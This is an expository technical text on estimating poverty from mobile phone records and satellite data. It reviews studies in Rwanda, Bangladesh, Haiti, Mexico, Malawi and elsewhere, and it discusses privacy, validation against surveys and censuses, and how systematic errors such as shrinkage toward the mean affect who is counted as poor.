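Some features of phone records have an intuitive link to wealth. In many countries, a person short of airtime calls a better-off friend and hangs up before the friend answers, as a request to call back. Someone who receives many such missed calls is probably richer than the callers. Most other features have no intuitive link, so researchers use a model to find which ones correlate with wealth as measured in a survey.

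### Rwanda: estimates for individuals

*Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) tested this with anonymised records of billions of calls and other interactions on Rwanda's largest mobile network. In July 2009, interviewers phoned a random sample of 856 subscribers from across the country, asked about their possessions and housing, and requested permission to link the answers to their phone records. The researchers combined the answers into an asset index and computed several thousand features from each person's phone records.

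The researchers had more features than people, so they used an elastic net. It adds a second penalty, λ₁ Σₖ |βₖ|, to the ridge regression used in MOSAIKS. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes features that contribute little.

The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.68 for people whose answers the model had not seen, so the model explained about 46% of the variation between individuals. Given one random person from the poorest quarter of the sample and one from the rest, the model would rank the first as poorer 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would do so 72% of the time if the first person came from the poorest 5%. The same method predicted who owned a refrigerator quite well (88%) and who owned a motorcycle less well (67%).

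The researchers then predicted the wealth of the network's other 1.5 million subscribers and averaged the predictions by place. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, the averages had a correlation of 0.92 with wealth in the 2010 DHS, which covered 12,792 households. Across the 492 DHS clusters, the correlation was 0.79. As with satellite estimates, averaging does not remove errors that a whole district shares, for instance if poor coverage makes everyone there call less. Part of the correlation comes from the large wealth gap between Rwanda's towns and countryside, though there was still a correlation within urban areas and within rural ones. The published map shows groups as small as 5 to 15 subscribers, and no other data existed to check it at that scale.

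In 2009 the network reached only about 10% of Rwandans, but Blumenstock and colleagues found the same district correlation whether they compared their estimates with all DHS households or only with those that owned a phone. They attribute this to similar patterns of phone adoption across regions, which other countries may not have. The method also gives no individual estimates for people without phones.

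The phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, whereas a national household survey typically costs more than $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months. The phone-based estimates also matched the 2010 distribution of wealth better than the previous DHS, from 2007. But the cost comparison favors the phone method, because the study also depended on access to the operator's records and on a full DHS to confirm the district estimates.

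### Bangladesh: one country, three measures of poverty

Steele, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping poverty using mobile phone and satellite data*, combined the two sources in Bangladesh. They had four months of records from Grameenphone, the largest operator, and 25 map layers, including night lights, vegetation, climate and distance to roads. To protect subscribers, they used averages for each cell tower. They divided the country into areas, each containing all the points closest to one tower. These areas ranged from about 60 metres across in cities to 5 km in the countryside.

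The researchers predicted three labels. The first was the 2011 DHS wealth index, averaged over 600 clusters. The second was the Progress out of Poverty Index (PPI), which uses ten questions to estimate how likely a household is to spend less than a poverty line, here $2.50 a day. The third was income, which Grameenphone's interviewers recorded by asking people to choose a bracket. The table gives the R² for the held-back test areas.

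| Label | Phone data | Satellite and map data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS wealth index | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Progress out of Poverty Index | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Phone data were most useful in cities, where towers stand close together. There they predicted the wealth index about as well as satellite and map data did (0.70 and 0.71), and a model combining both reached 0.78. In the countryside, phone data predicted it less well than satellite and map data (0.50 compared with 0.62). The combined model estimated lower wealth in the slums of Dhaka than in the rest of the city.

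The much larger difference is between the wealth index and the other two labels, income and the PPI. Steele and colleagues point out that income and consumption are less stable than assets. This helps explain the result for income but not for the PPI, whose ten questions are about household characteristics and possessions.

They also note that the DHS averages over clusters of households, while the other surveys interviewed scattered individuals, so those labels contain more noise. Even a perfect map of area averages cannot predict which households a surveyor happened to pick. If *n* households represent each area and the correlation between neighbours is ρ, the highest R² it can reach is

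ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If ρ is 0.2, the limit is 0.83 with 20 households sampled per area and 0.20 with one. The 6,000 PPI respondents lived in roughly 500 areas, an average of 12 per area, which gives a limit of 0.75. Noise therefore explains little of the gap, unless neighbours' PPI scores are much less similar than a ρ of 0.2 implies.

R² may also be lower for the PPI and income because they cover a narrower range of welfare. The wealth index separates households from the poorest to the richest, but the PPI's questions are designed to identify the poor, and few of the income respondents were in the upper brackets.

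The published errors suggest a further problem with the PPI model. Its typical error is 57 percentage points, but the measured values lie between 12 and 99.7, so guessing 56 for every area would never be wrong by more than 44 points. Either the predictions came out on the wrong scale or the error figures contain a mistake, so the PPI result is weak evidence about how well phones or satellites predict consumption. The researchers' PPI predictions for larger subdistricts had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with existing small area estimates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the PPI's questions and the earlier estimates come from the same 2010 household survey.

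### Current accuracy

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* by predicting several measures for the same people. They linked surveys to phone records in four countries and ran the same experiments in each.

| Country | People surveyed | Who was in the sample | Correlation with asset index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo | 4,345 | whole country | 0.59 |
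| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | whole country | 0.44 |
| Malawi | 5,469 | five largest cities | 0.42 |
| Afghanistan | 528 | rural households in one province | 0.20 |

For consumption, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.54. These were somewhat lower than for assets, but the gap was much smaller than in Bangladesh. Correlations for income were around zero, and those for food security were at most 0.17. Phone records, like images, therefore reveal little about who is short of food this month. *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) also found that phone records in Haiti predicted spending much less accurately than wealth, especially among similar rural communities.

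The phone models clearly outperformed a baseline that used only each household's location. This is the best evidence that phone records capture differences between neighbours, which images miss. But the differences they capture are still coarse. When Aiken and colleagues restricted the two national samples to rural people, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37, which means the models explained at most 14% of the variation.

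In their results, models that used only call records were nearly as accurate as models that used all the records, reaching 0.52 in the best case. Mobile money records alone reached 0.33, and internet use alone reached 0.14. Accuracy rose quickly as the number of people surveyed increased to 1,000 or 2,000, and more slowly after that.

Phone and satellite data still seem to complement each other for choosing areas rather than individuals. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*) used data from 2012 and 2013 to identify the 25 poorest of Sri Lanka's 331 divisions, as ranked by a census asset index. A model using both sources found 86% of them, compared with 69% for satellite and map data and 67% for phone data. Some of the gain may come from daytime image features that only the combined model had.

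### Shared phones and multiple SIM cards

An estimate for an individual is an estimate for a SIM card. If a couple share one, they appear in the records as a single busy subscriber with many contacts, who may look richer than either of them. Someone who switches between two operators' SIM cards to get cheaper calls appears in each operator's records as a person who rarely phones.

The survey label often describes a household, while the phone belongs to one member, so a husband and wife with separate phones could receive different estimates of their household's wealth. In three of the four countries, Aiken and colleagues used the household head's number if there was one, and otherwise another member's.

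One operator's records also leave out its competitors' customers. In Afghanistan in 2015, about 70% of people had a phone and 30% of those used the network that Blumenstock studied, so its records covered roughly a fifth of the population. Algama and colleagues point out that averaging the records of the operator's nearby customers does not solve this problem, since customers of other networks may differ from them.

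### How models decay

The relationship between phone use and wealth depends on local prices and habits. Blumenstock trained one model in Rwanda and another in Afghanistan. The Rwandan model had an R² of 0.33 among Rwandans but 0.05 among Afghans, and the Afghan model had an R² of 0.07 in Rwanda. One possible reason is that deliberate missed calls indicate who is richer only where people have the custom of making them.

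Phone habits also change within a country. Suppose a model predicts wealth as 20 + 0.5 × (calls per week). A trader who makes 60 calls scores 50, and a labourer who makes 20 scores 30. If calls become cheaper and everyone makes twice as many, the order stays the same, but both scores rise and fewer people fall below a fixed cutoff. If instead the trader moves 45 of her 60 calls to WhatsApp, her score drops to 27.5 and the model ranks her as poorer than the labourer. The operator's records still show how much data she uses, but not whom she calls on WhatsApp.

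Models that digital lenders use to predict repayment have also become less accurate when applied to a later period. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) reports how often a model ranked a borrower who repaid above one who did not. When researchers trained the models on an earlier period and tested them on a later one, this rate fell from 76% to 60% for one model and from 71% to 63% for another. They had only one pair of periods to compare.

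The most direct evidence on wealth comes from Haiti, where *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 people surveyed in person in 2018 and again by phone in 2021. Predictions from a model trained on the 2018 data had a correlation with wealth of 0.44 in 2018 and 0.37 in 2021. A new model trained on the 2021 data did worse, at 0.32. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, that the old model was less accurate.) The old model may have had an advantage because its training data included the same people. Still, the result suggests that the phone records had become less informative, in which case retraining would not restore the lost accuracy.

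The pandemic, the spread of WhatsApp and noisier answers in a phone interview could all have contributed. People's positions had also changed, and only 41% of the poorest fifth in 2018 were still in the poorest fifth in 2021. None of the ten most important features in the 2018 model was in the new model's top ten, and the number of mobile-data transactions now ranked first. Such rankings are unstable, though, because there were so few people and almost a thousand overlapping features.

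The Haitian data also suggest that phone records reveal little about differences among the poor. The rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth was 0.37 across the full 2018 sample of 1,129 people but only 0.06 within the poorest third.

Nobody yet knows how often such a model needs new survey data. The four-country study could not test this, because it had only one survey from each country.

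### Access, consent and privacy

Anyone can download Landsat images, but phone records belong to the operators. The company that supplied the Rwandan records remains anonymous, and other researchers cannot get the records to check the results. Some operators share only processed data. In Haiti, for instance, Flowminder and the operator Digicel run a platform that gives approved organisations aggregated estimates of population and movement. A World Bank programme supports the use of phone data in 24 countries, according to the bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*.

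An operator can permit researchers to use phone records without its customers' consent. The 856 Rwandans in the phone survey agreed to the use of their records, but the researchers also estimated the wealth of 1.5 million people they had not interviewed. Researchers may also be unable to ask for consent later, as in Haiti, where they could no longer reach people whose lines had been inactive for more than six months and included them after consulting their ethics board. Algama and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not document the consent or ethics review behind the Sri Lankan records.

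Removing names does not make phone records anonymous. A person's movements form a distinctive pattern, so someone who knows where a neighbour was at a few particular times may be able to find her record and see the rest of it. Averages for each tower reveal less, but they provide no formal guarantee of privacy and cannot provide estimates for individuals.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee by adding random noise. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's records and any set of results *S*,

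P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about a particular person. This is a problem when the result is a decision about that person, because a small ε means her records can barely affect whether she gets aid. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes a variant for such decisions and finds that large gains in privacy often come with a relatively small loss of accuracy in choosing recipients.

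For statistics about areas, protecting privacy reduces accuracy more when each figure covers fewer people. *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (2023) examines this trade-off between privacy and accuracy for decisions in pandemics, natural disasters and outbreaks of violence. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.5, a standard method randomly changes a count by about 3 people in either direction. This barely affects the count in a town with 2,000 poor subscribers, but a hamlet with five could appear to have two or eight.

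## How well do the estimates agree with surveys and censuses?

Researchers usually test a satellite model by cross-validation. They set some survey clusters aside, fit the model to the rest, predict the wealth of the clusters they set aside, and calculate R² from the differences between predicted and surveyed values. They repeat this with other clusters set aside until every cluster has a prediction from a model fitted without it. Yeh and colleagues used a test of this kind to obtain the squared correlation of 0.70 that they reported for Africa.

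Testing a model against survey data can understate its accuracy, because the survey values contain errors and the published cluster locations are wrong by up to several kilometres. It can also overstate accuracy, because many test clusters lie close to training clusters.

### Noise in the survey values

As in the Bangladesh study, a surveyed average depends on which households the interviewers happened to visit, but researchers usually treat it as the truth. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), for example, treats each cluster's average DHS wealth index as ground truth. The surveys it uses reached 20,000 to 60,000 households in 1,000 to 5,000 clusters.

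Suppose that true wealth has a variance of 100 between clusters and that the choice of households adds a sampling variance of 25. The surveyed values then have a variance of 125. A model that predicts the true wealth of every cluster exactly still has a mean squared error of 25 against the surveyed values, so its R² is 1 − 25/125, or 0.80.

An imperfect model loses the same proportion, provided that its errors are unrelated to the sampling errors:

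R² against the survey = 0.80 × R² against the truth.

A model that scores 0.60 in the usual test would therefore score 0.75 against the true values. If the survey had sampled half as many households per cluster, the sampling variance would be 50, the highest possible R² would be 0.67, and the same model would score 0.50. This makes it risky to compare R² between countries whose surveys differ in design. It also means that some of the improvement Yeh and colleagues saw when they averaged villages into districts probably came from better survey averages.

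Researchers can estimate the sampling variance from the differences between households in the same cluster and correct R² for it. The correction doesn't account for mistakes that affect a whole cluster, such as those made when an interview team rushes through the questions about possessions.

### Displaced coordinates

The DHS shifts cluster locations to protect privacy, and these shifts cause more error when each image covers less land. It moves about 1% of rural clusters by up to 10 km and the rest by up to 5 km. The African model's wide tiles therefore usually contain the village, but a tile 1 km wide never does if the shift is more than about 0.7 km. If shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 5 km, 86% of rural clusters move farther than that. Sharper images of smaller areas may add little as long as the labels come from displaced clusters.

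Displacement makes the model worse, because the regression pairs a village's wealth with an image of fields or of another village and so gives too little weight to the features that matter. It also lowers the model's test score, because the test images are just as misplaced. This second effect doesn't carry over to a map made with the finished model, because researchers then know exactly where each image is. A map can therefore be somewhat more accurate than its published R² indicates.

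*Improving estimates of mean welfare and uncertainty in developing countries* (Merfeld and Newhouse, 2023) tested whether results from samples with exact locations also hold for Malawi's 2019 Integrated Household Survey, a real survey with shifted coordinates. The machine-learning methods were still more accurate than the traditional linear model.

### Neighbours on both sides of the split

If researchers choose the test clusters at random, most of them have a training cluster nearby. Two clusters 3 km apart share about half the pixels in their 6.72 km tiles. Wealth also changes gradually across a landscape, so copying the wealth of the nearest surveyed cluster would do fairly well in such a test without any images. A model can similarly reach a high R² by matching a particular region's soil colour or street pattern to the average wealth there, but this does not help in a region that no surveyor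 has visited.

Spatial cross-validation reduces the problem by setting aside whole blocks of land, so that test clusters are far from training clusters. The strictest version sets aside whole countries to measure zero-shot transfer, which is how well a model does in a place that supplied none of its labels. This is too strict if the country has a recent survey and the map only fills the gaps between clusters, but a random split is far too lenient if the country has no survey.

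Accuracy can fall sharply when a model is used in a country it wasn't trained on. According to the Center for Global Development, an early satellite model of consumption had an R² of 0.38 when researchers trained it in Tanzania and used it in Uganda, and 0.19 when they trained it in Malawi and used it in Nigeria. When they restricted the test to places near the global poverty line, R² was about 0.1 for all countries combined. Yeh and colleagues also tested on countries outside the training data and got an R² of 0.70, but they trained on many countries at once and predicted assets instead of consumption.

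Within a country the loss seems to be smaller. Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, drew artificial surveys from the censuses of seven countries and predicted an asset index for every district or similar area. Their most accurate method was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The correlation between its predictions and the census values averaged 0.92 in areas with at least one surveyed village and 0.83 in areas without any. The squared correlations are 0.84 and 0.69.

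Distance from the training data explains less than half of this loss. Merfeld and colleagues drew 100 surveys per country, so they could compare the same area in draws that included it and draws that did not. In this comparison, the average gap in prediction error shrank from 0.024 to 0.010 on the scale of the asset index. The rest of the gap arises because surveys sample villages in proportion to their population, so the areas they miss tend to be small and rural, and the model has little training data for such places. No way of splitting a survey can fully correct for this, because the test clusters come from the same survey and also underrepresent small places.

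### A test against known poverty rates

These problems would disappear if researchers could compare predictions with true values instead of survey estimates. Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, came close to this for Mexico. The country's 2015 Intercensal Survey is so large that they could treat it as a complete census and take each municipality's poverty rate in it as the true rate. Corral, Himelein and colleagues (2021), in *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?*, had already used the survey this way, as a pseudo-census of roughly 3.9 million households.

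They drew 500 samples from the pseudo-census and produced a poverty map from each sample with each method. The difference between a municipality's average estimate over the 500 samples and its true poverty rate is the bias of the method there. The estimates also vary from one sample to the next, and the mean squared error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

If a municipality's true poverty rate is 40%, and the 500 estimates average 46% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean squared error is 6² + 5² = 61, or a typical error of about 8 points. Nobody can do this calculation for a real survey, because there is only one sample and the true rate is unknown.

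The most demanding of the traditional methods needs census records for individual households. It works like the method of Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw, but it also uses what the survey found in the area itself. Suppose the households surveyed in an area are on average richer than the equation predicts. The method, called empirical best prediction, adds a share γ of that difference to the estimate for the whole area:

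γ = (variance of area effects) / (variance of area effects + variance of household effects / *n*),

where *n* is the number of households surveyed there. With invented variances of 0.04 for areas and 0.36 for households, γ is 0.53 for 10 households and 0.85 for 50. For an area without any surveyed households it is zero, and the estimate depends entirely on the equation. This partly answers Tarozzi and Deaton's objection that census-based maps ignore what is peculiar to an area, but only where the survey went.

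Another traditional method skips the household records and relates each municipality's poverty rate directly to its average characteristics. Corral and colleagues made the machine-learning maps using gradient boosting with census averages for each municipality, publicly available geographic data such as satellite products, or both.

The World Bank's *small area estimation for SDG monitoring* (2022) gives early results for 1,865 municipalities. Direct estimates had the least bias but the largest mean squared error, while empirical best prediction from census records had the smallest error. The error of gradient boosting depended on the data used. With only geographic data it was the second largest, but with census averages for the sampled neighbourhoods it was very close to the smallest.

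In the working-paper version, *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (2023), the map built from public geographic data, which was the one most like existing machine-learning maps, also did no better than the traditional methods in simulated aid programmes. Combining geographic and census data worked better than using geographic data alone.

*Poverty Mapping Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the Intercensal Survey, the source of the "true" rates, records income from work and transfers but not total household income. The two measures are closely related, with an R² of about 0.9, but the difference could matter for a farm family that eats much of what it grows. This makes every method's errors somewhat harder to interpret, though it doesn't explain why census data did so much better than geographic data.

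### How the usual test picks the wrong method

Most studies of satellite models evaluate a map by comparing it with direct estimates. Corral and colleagues also checked which method a researcher would have chosen this way, and it was often not the most accurate one. In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, they give two reasons: the direct estimates are noisy, and correlation does not reflect whether predictions are too high or too low everywhere.

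An invented example with five municipalities shows how the choice can go wrong. All figures are poverty rates in per cent.

| Municipality | True rate | Direct estimate | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 55 | 35 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 75 | 55 |
| **Squared correlation with direct estimates** | | | **0.64** | **0.45** |
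| **Average error against true rates** | | | **15 points** | **4 points** |

Map 1 has the higher correlation, which is the usual test, although it overstates the poverty rate by 15 percentage points everywhere. If the government funds every municipality with a poverty rate of at least 50%, it would fund C, D and E using Map 1, but only D and E, the correct choice, using Map 2. But Map 1 ranks all five municipalities correctly, so it would be the better guide for a programme that funds the poorest places first. A high correlation is useful evidence that a map can rank places, but not that it can be used to set a cutoff or count the poor.

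This weakness applies to correlation and its square, but not to an R² calculated from squared errors, as in the ten-village example.

Noise that is unrelated to the methods' predictions lowers every method's score by the same proportion, so it does not change their ranking. The ranking can change if a method reproduces the noise. In the example, a map that copied the direct estimates would have a squared correlation of 1 with them, but its average error against the true values would be 8 points, twice that of Map 2. A flexible model can partly reproduce the noise if it is tested on the same survey it was fitted to. Setting clusters aside for testing prevents this, but some researchers compare finished maps with direct estimates from the training survey.

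### Tests with more favourable results

Merfeld and colleagues also used known values as the benchmark but reached a much more positive conclusion about public geographic data. Their artificial surveys imitated the two-stage design of real ones. They used public data, including land cover, night lights, weather, air pollution and estimated population, to calculate several hundred features for small groups of villages. They then predicted the asset index for each group, averaged the predictions over larger areas and compared these averages with the census. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, averaged over 100 surveys per country.

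| Country | Census year | Number of areas | Correlation with census asset index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 2019 | 346 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Madagascar | 2017 | 1,515 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Malawi | 2018 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mozambique | 2017 | 1,282 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Sri Lanka | 2012 | 331 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Tanzania | 2012 | 169 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Vietnam | 2019 | 711 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

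These are high correlations for predictions that use no census data. In every country, gradient boosting had a higher correlation than empirical best prediction given the same geographic features. Adding the random image features of MOSAIKS did not meaningfully improve the predictions on average, which suggests that simple public map layers already capture most of the useful information in such features for areas of this size.

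The results for poverty rates, which Merfeld and colleagues estimated only for Malawi and Tanzania, are less comfortable. Gradient boosting reached correlations of 0.85 and 0.86, yet it missed the poverty rate of an area by an average of 14 percentage points in Malawi and 7 in Tanzania. About half of Malawians were poor by the study's definition, so a typical area might have a true rate of 50% and an estimate of 36% or 64%. The model could still give a rough ordering of areas, but a ministry that divides its budget according to these estimated rates would send many areas far too much or too little. (The method's 95% intervals also contained the true value less often than they should have, at 85% for poverty.)

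The comparison is also an easier test for the model than it looks, because neither census recorded consumption. Merfeld and colleagues predicted each household's consumption from the assets recorded in the census and counted the households with the lowest predictions as poor. Their "true" poverty rate is therefore a function of assets. If drought has cut consumption in a district but its people still own the same things, the benchmark doesn't reflect the drop, and missing it doesn't lower a satellite model's measured accuracy.

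van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is a poverty map based on remote sensing data*, kept consumption as the outcome but had no known poverty rates to compare with. van der Weide and colleagues combined Malawi's 2010/11 household survey with the 2008 census to make a conventional poverty map. They then put the census aside and made a second map from the same survey and satellite data. The two maps revealed the same broad geography of poverty, and the researchers considered the results encouraging, though they added that the assessment depends partly on the criteria. For some areas the two estimates differed markedly.

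Those differences do not prove that the satellite map is wrong, since the census-based map also consists of predictions. Agreement between the maps is also weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, because both maps depend on the same survey households. If the families interviewed in one region happened to be unusually rich, both maps could overestimate welfare there.

In *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues found that adding satellite imagery to a household survey can improve the precision and accuracy of estimated municipal poverty rates, even though the survey was not designed to represent municipalities. This is consistent with the early Mexican results, in which the map from geographic data also had smaller errors than the survey alone. That map looked poor because it was compared with maps that could use a census.

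### Averages in place of household data

Because satellite features are the same for every family in a tile, a particular problem arises when a researcher uses them to predict the consumption of individual households and then counts how many fall below the poverty line. Corral Rodas (2025), in *When Aggregation Misleads*, explains it with the formula for the poverty rate of an area in which the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve:

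poverty rate = Φ((ln *z* − *m*) / *s*).

Here *z* is the poverty line, *m* is the average of log consumption in the area, *s* is its standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The rate depends on both the area's average and how unequal it is. When all the predictors are averages, the model can estimate *m* reasonably well, but it treats most of the differences between households as random error and assumes that error is about the same size everywhere.

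In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same average log consumption of 1.40, and the poverty line of $3 has a logarithm of 1.10. The standard deviation of log consumption, *s*, is 0.4 in the more equal district and 0.8 in the less equal one, so their true poverty rates are 23% and 35%. A model that assumes *s* = 0.6 for both estimates a rate of 31% for each. It gets both averages right, but both poverty rates wrong, and it fails to show which district has more poverty. If the average were at the poverty line, the rate would be 50% at any level of inequality, and the model would make no error. The bias therefore varies with the poverty line and the district.

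Corral Rodas compared models on 1,000 artificial populations, each with 500,000 households in 100 areas. A model that used household characteristics had an R² of about 0.60, and one that used only the averages of those characteristics had an R² of about 0.17. The second model gave biased poverty rates at poverty lines throughout the distribution, and the bias was smallest where the predicted spread of consumption happened to match the true spread. He fitted the models to the same data he applied them to, so the bias cannot come from an unlucky sample.

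The obvious remedy is to predict each place's poverty rate directly, without first modeling individual households, as Merfeld and colleagues did. Models of average village wealth also avoid the problem because they do not apply a poverty line, but they therefore do not estimate how many people in the village are poor.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. Dang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating alternative approaches to small area estimation of poverty*, compared seven approaches using five rounds of Mexican and Brazilian census data. Unlike most censuses, these record income from work, so the researchers could calculate poverty rates from reported incomes. When they removed the household characteristics and kept only neighbourhood and municipal averages, the rank correlation between estimated and true poverty rates fell by only 0.002 in Mexico, to 0.954,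 and 0.004 in Brazil, to 0.965. A simulated transfer programme also reduced poverty by slightly less, with a difference of about 0.01 percentage points in Mexico and 0.13 in Brazil.

Rank correlation can be high even when a model overstates poverty everywhere, so these figures don't fully answer Corral Rodas's concern about bias. The transfer simulation is more persuasive, but its results also depend mostly on choosing the right places. The bias is still a concern for a programme that needs an estimate of the number of poor people in a district.

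Dang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between earlier studies to survey weights. Each interviewed household has a weight equal to the number of households it represents. Suppose a survey interviews 50 households in a city of a million households and 25 in a rural municipality of 5,000. A city household then has a weight of 20,000 and a rural one 200, so a single city interview affects the fitted equation as much as a hundred rural ones. Any sampling error in the city distorts the estimates for the whole country. Rescaling the weights prevents this. For instance, the weights in each municipality can be made to add up to the number of interviews there, so that each interview counts about equally.

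In Mexico, where the population is very unevenly distributed across municipalities, raw weights greatly reduced accuracy, especially for models that had only municipal averages. In some earlier comparisons, errors attributed to missing household data may therefore have come from the weighting. The team released its code in 2026 as *Reproducibility package for Evaluating Alternative Approaches To Small Area Estimation Of Poverty*, so others can check how much of the disagreement rescaling removes.

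### Why the results differ

Dang and colleagues compared only predictors from censuses, so their results don't show how good satellite data are. The main tests of satellite data differ in several ways at once.

| | Corral and colleagues | Merfeld and colleagues | van der Weide and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country** | Mexico | seven in Africa and Asia | Malawi |
| **Geographic predictors** | averages for each municipality | several hundred features for each group of villages | satellite data |
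| **Outcome** | income poverty | asset index, and poverty in two countries | consumption poverty |
| **Benchmark** | incomes in a very large survey | assets in the census, or poverty predicted from them | map made from a census and the same survey |
| **Verdict on geographic data** | poor | good | encouraging, with marked local differences |

The level of detail in the predictors probably matters. If a municipality contains a prosperous town and poor hill villages, its average night lights and land cover describe neither the town nor the villages. Merfeld and colleagues kept such places separate until the last step, which also gave them many more data points for training their models.

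The outcome being predicted probably matters at least as much, since the phone studies in Bangladesh and in the four countries that Aiken and colleagues compared also predicted assets much better than income. The seven-country test cannot isolate this effect because its poverty rates are also based on assets.

The size of the areas does not seem to explain the difference, although larger areas should be easier to estimate because errors within them cancel out. In the seven-country test, Tanzania's areas average about 5,600 km² and Madagascar's about 400 km², yet the correlations are almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.91.

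Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a good result. Corral and colleagues measured errors in the poverty rate and compared geographic data with a census. Merfeld and colleagues emphasized correlations and compared several methods that all used only geographic data. The same map of Malawi can have a correlation of 0.85 and an average error of 14 points, so each side could cite it in support of its view.

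For a country with a recent census, the Mexican results are a strong reason to use it, alone or with satellite data. The choice is harder where the census is old. In the Malawian comparison, the census was only two or three years older than the survey, a much smaller gap than in many poor countries. Dang and colleagues found that models without household characteristics tend to stay more accurate when the census is out of date, which is somewhat encouraging for satellite models because they also lack those characteristics. But none of these tests directly compared new images with a census from ten or fifteen years earlier, and many statistics offices have to choose between the two.

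## Which errors are systematic, and whom do they disadvantage?

Errors as large as those in the Malawian test do more harm when they are systematic than when they are random. If a map consistently makes the same kinds of places look richer than they are, the same communities lose out in every programme that uses it. Part of the error in satellite models is systematic in this way, mainly because of how researchers train the models.

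### Why predictions shrink toward the mean

The model is trained to minimize the total squared error on the survey labels. Suppose three surveyed villages have an IWI of 8, 16 and 24 but look identical in satellite images, so the model must give all three the same prediction. Predicting 8 would be exactly right for the poorest village, but the squared errors would total 0 + 64 + 256 = 320. Predicting 16 gives the smallest possible total, 64 + 0 + 64 = 128. The model therefore predicts 16, which is 8 points too high for the poorest village and 8 too low for the richest.

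Across a whole country, too, the prediction for a place is roughly the average wealth of the surveyed places that look like it. Very poor villages nearly always resemble some villages that are less poor, which pulls their predictions up. Rich neighbourhoods resemble some that are less rich, which pulls theirs down. On average,

prediction = mean + *b* × (measured wealth − mean),

where the slope *b* is between 0 and 1. Write *y* for measured wealth and *ŷ* for the prediction. If the errors are unrelated to the predictions, as they are in a well-fitted regression, then

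*b* = Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / Var(*y*) = Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*) = R².

A model with an R² of 0.7, about the level that Yeh and colleagues reported for Africa, would therefore have a slope of 0.7. If mean measured wealth is 30, the model predicts 30 + 0.7 × (10 − 30) = 16 for a typical village at 10, and 51 for a typical neighbourhood at 60. An agency that helps every place predicted to fall below 15 would miss the village, although its measured wealth is well under 15, because only places below about 8.6 would typically qualify.

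The slope can also be lower than R². In the table of ten villages, R² is 0.80 but the slope is 0.61, which is why no village has a prediction below 20. A large ridge penalty and displaced cluster coordinates both narrow the range of predictions in this way.

Shrinkage is easy to overlook because it disappears when a researcher groups places by their predictions. Among places with a prediction of 16, the average measured wealth is about 16. The problem appears only when the researcher groups places by measured wealth and finds that the predictions for the poorest are too high. Both checks are correct, but only the second reveals the error that affects a family in a village with a measured wealth of 10.

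Comparing predictions with survey values somewhat exaggerates shrinkage. Some clusters have very low surveyed values partly because the interviewers happened to pick their poorest households, so the model's predictions for them should be higher than the survey values. With the variances from the earlier example (100 between clusters and 25 from sampling), a slope of 0.70 against survey values corresponds to a slope of 0.875 against true wealth.

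Shrinkage also distorts counts. Suppose wealth follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15, so that 16% of places are below 15. With an R² of 0.7, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 12.5, and 12% of them are below 15. The map would leave out a quarter of the poor places in the total. The random errors that analysts add in census-based small area estimation restore the spread and therefore the count, but they do not help to find the missing villages. (Regional averages and estimates of a programme's effect need corrections of their own.)

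### When the ranking changes

If every prediction shrinks by the same proportion, the order of places stays the same. A programme that starts with the lowest prediction and works upward would choose the same places as it would without shrinkage. The ranking becomes less accurate only if the predictions also contain noise or shrink more in some kinds of places than in others.

Shrinkage brings predictions closer together, which makes noise more likely to reverse the order of two villages. Villages with wealth scores of 10 and 14 have average predictions of 16 and 18.8, so the gap between them falls from 4 points to 2.8. With the bell curve above, predictions for equally wealthy villages scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 6.9. The model would then rank the two villages in the wrong order 39% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

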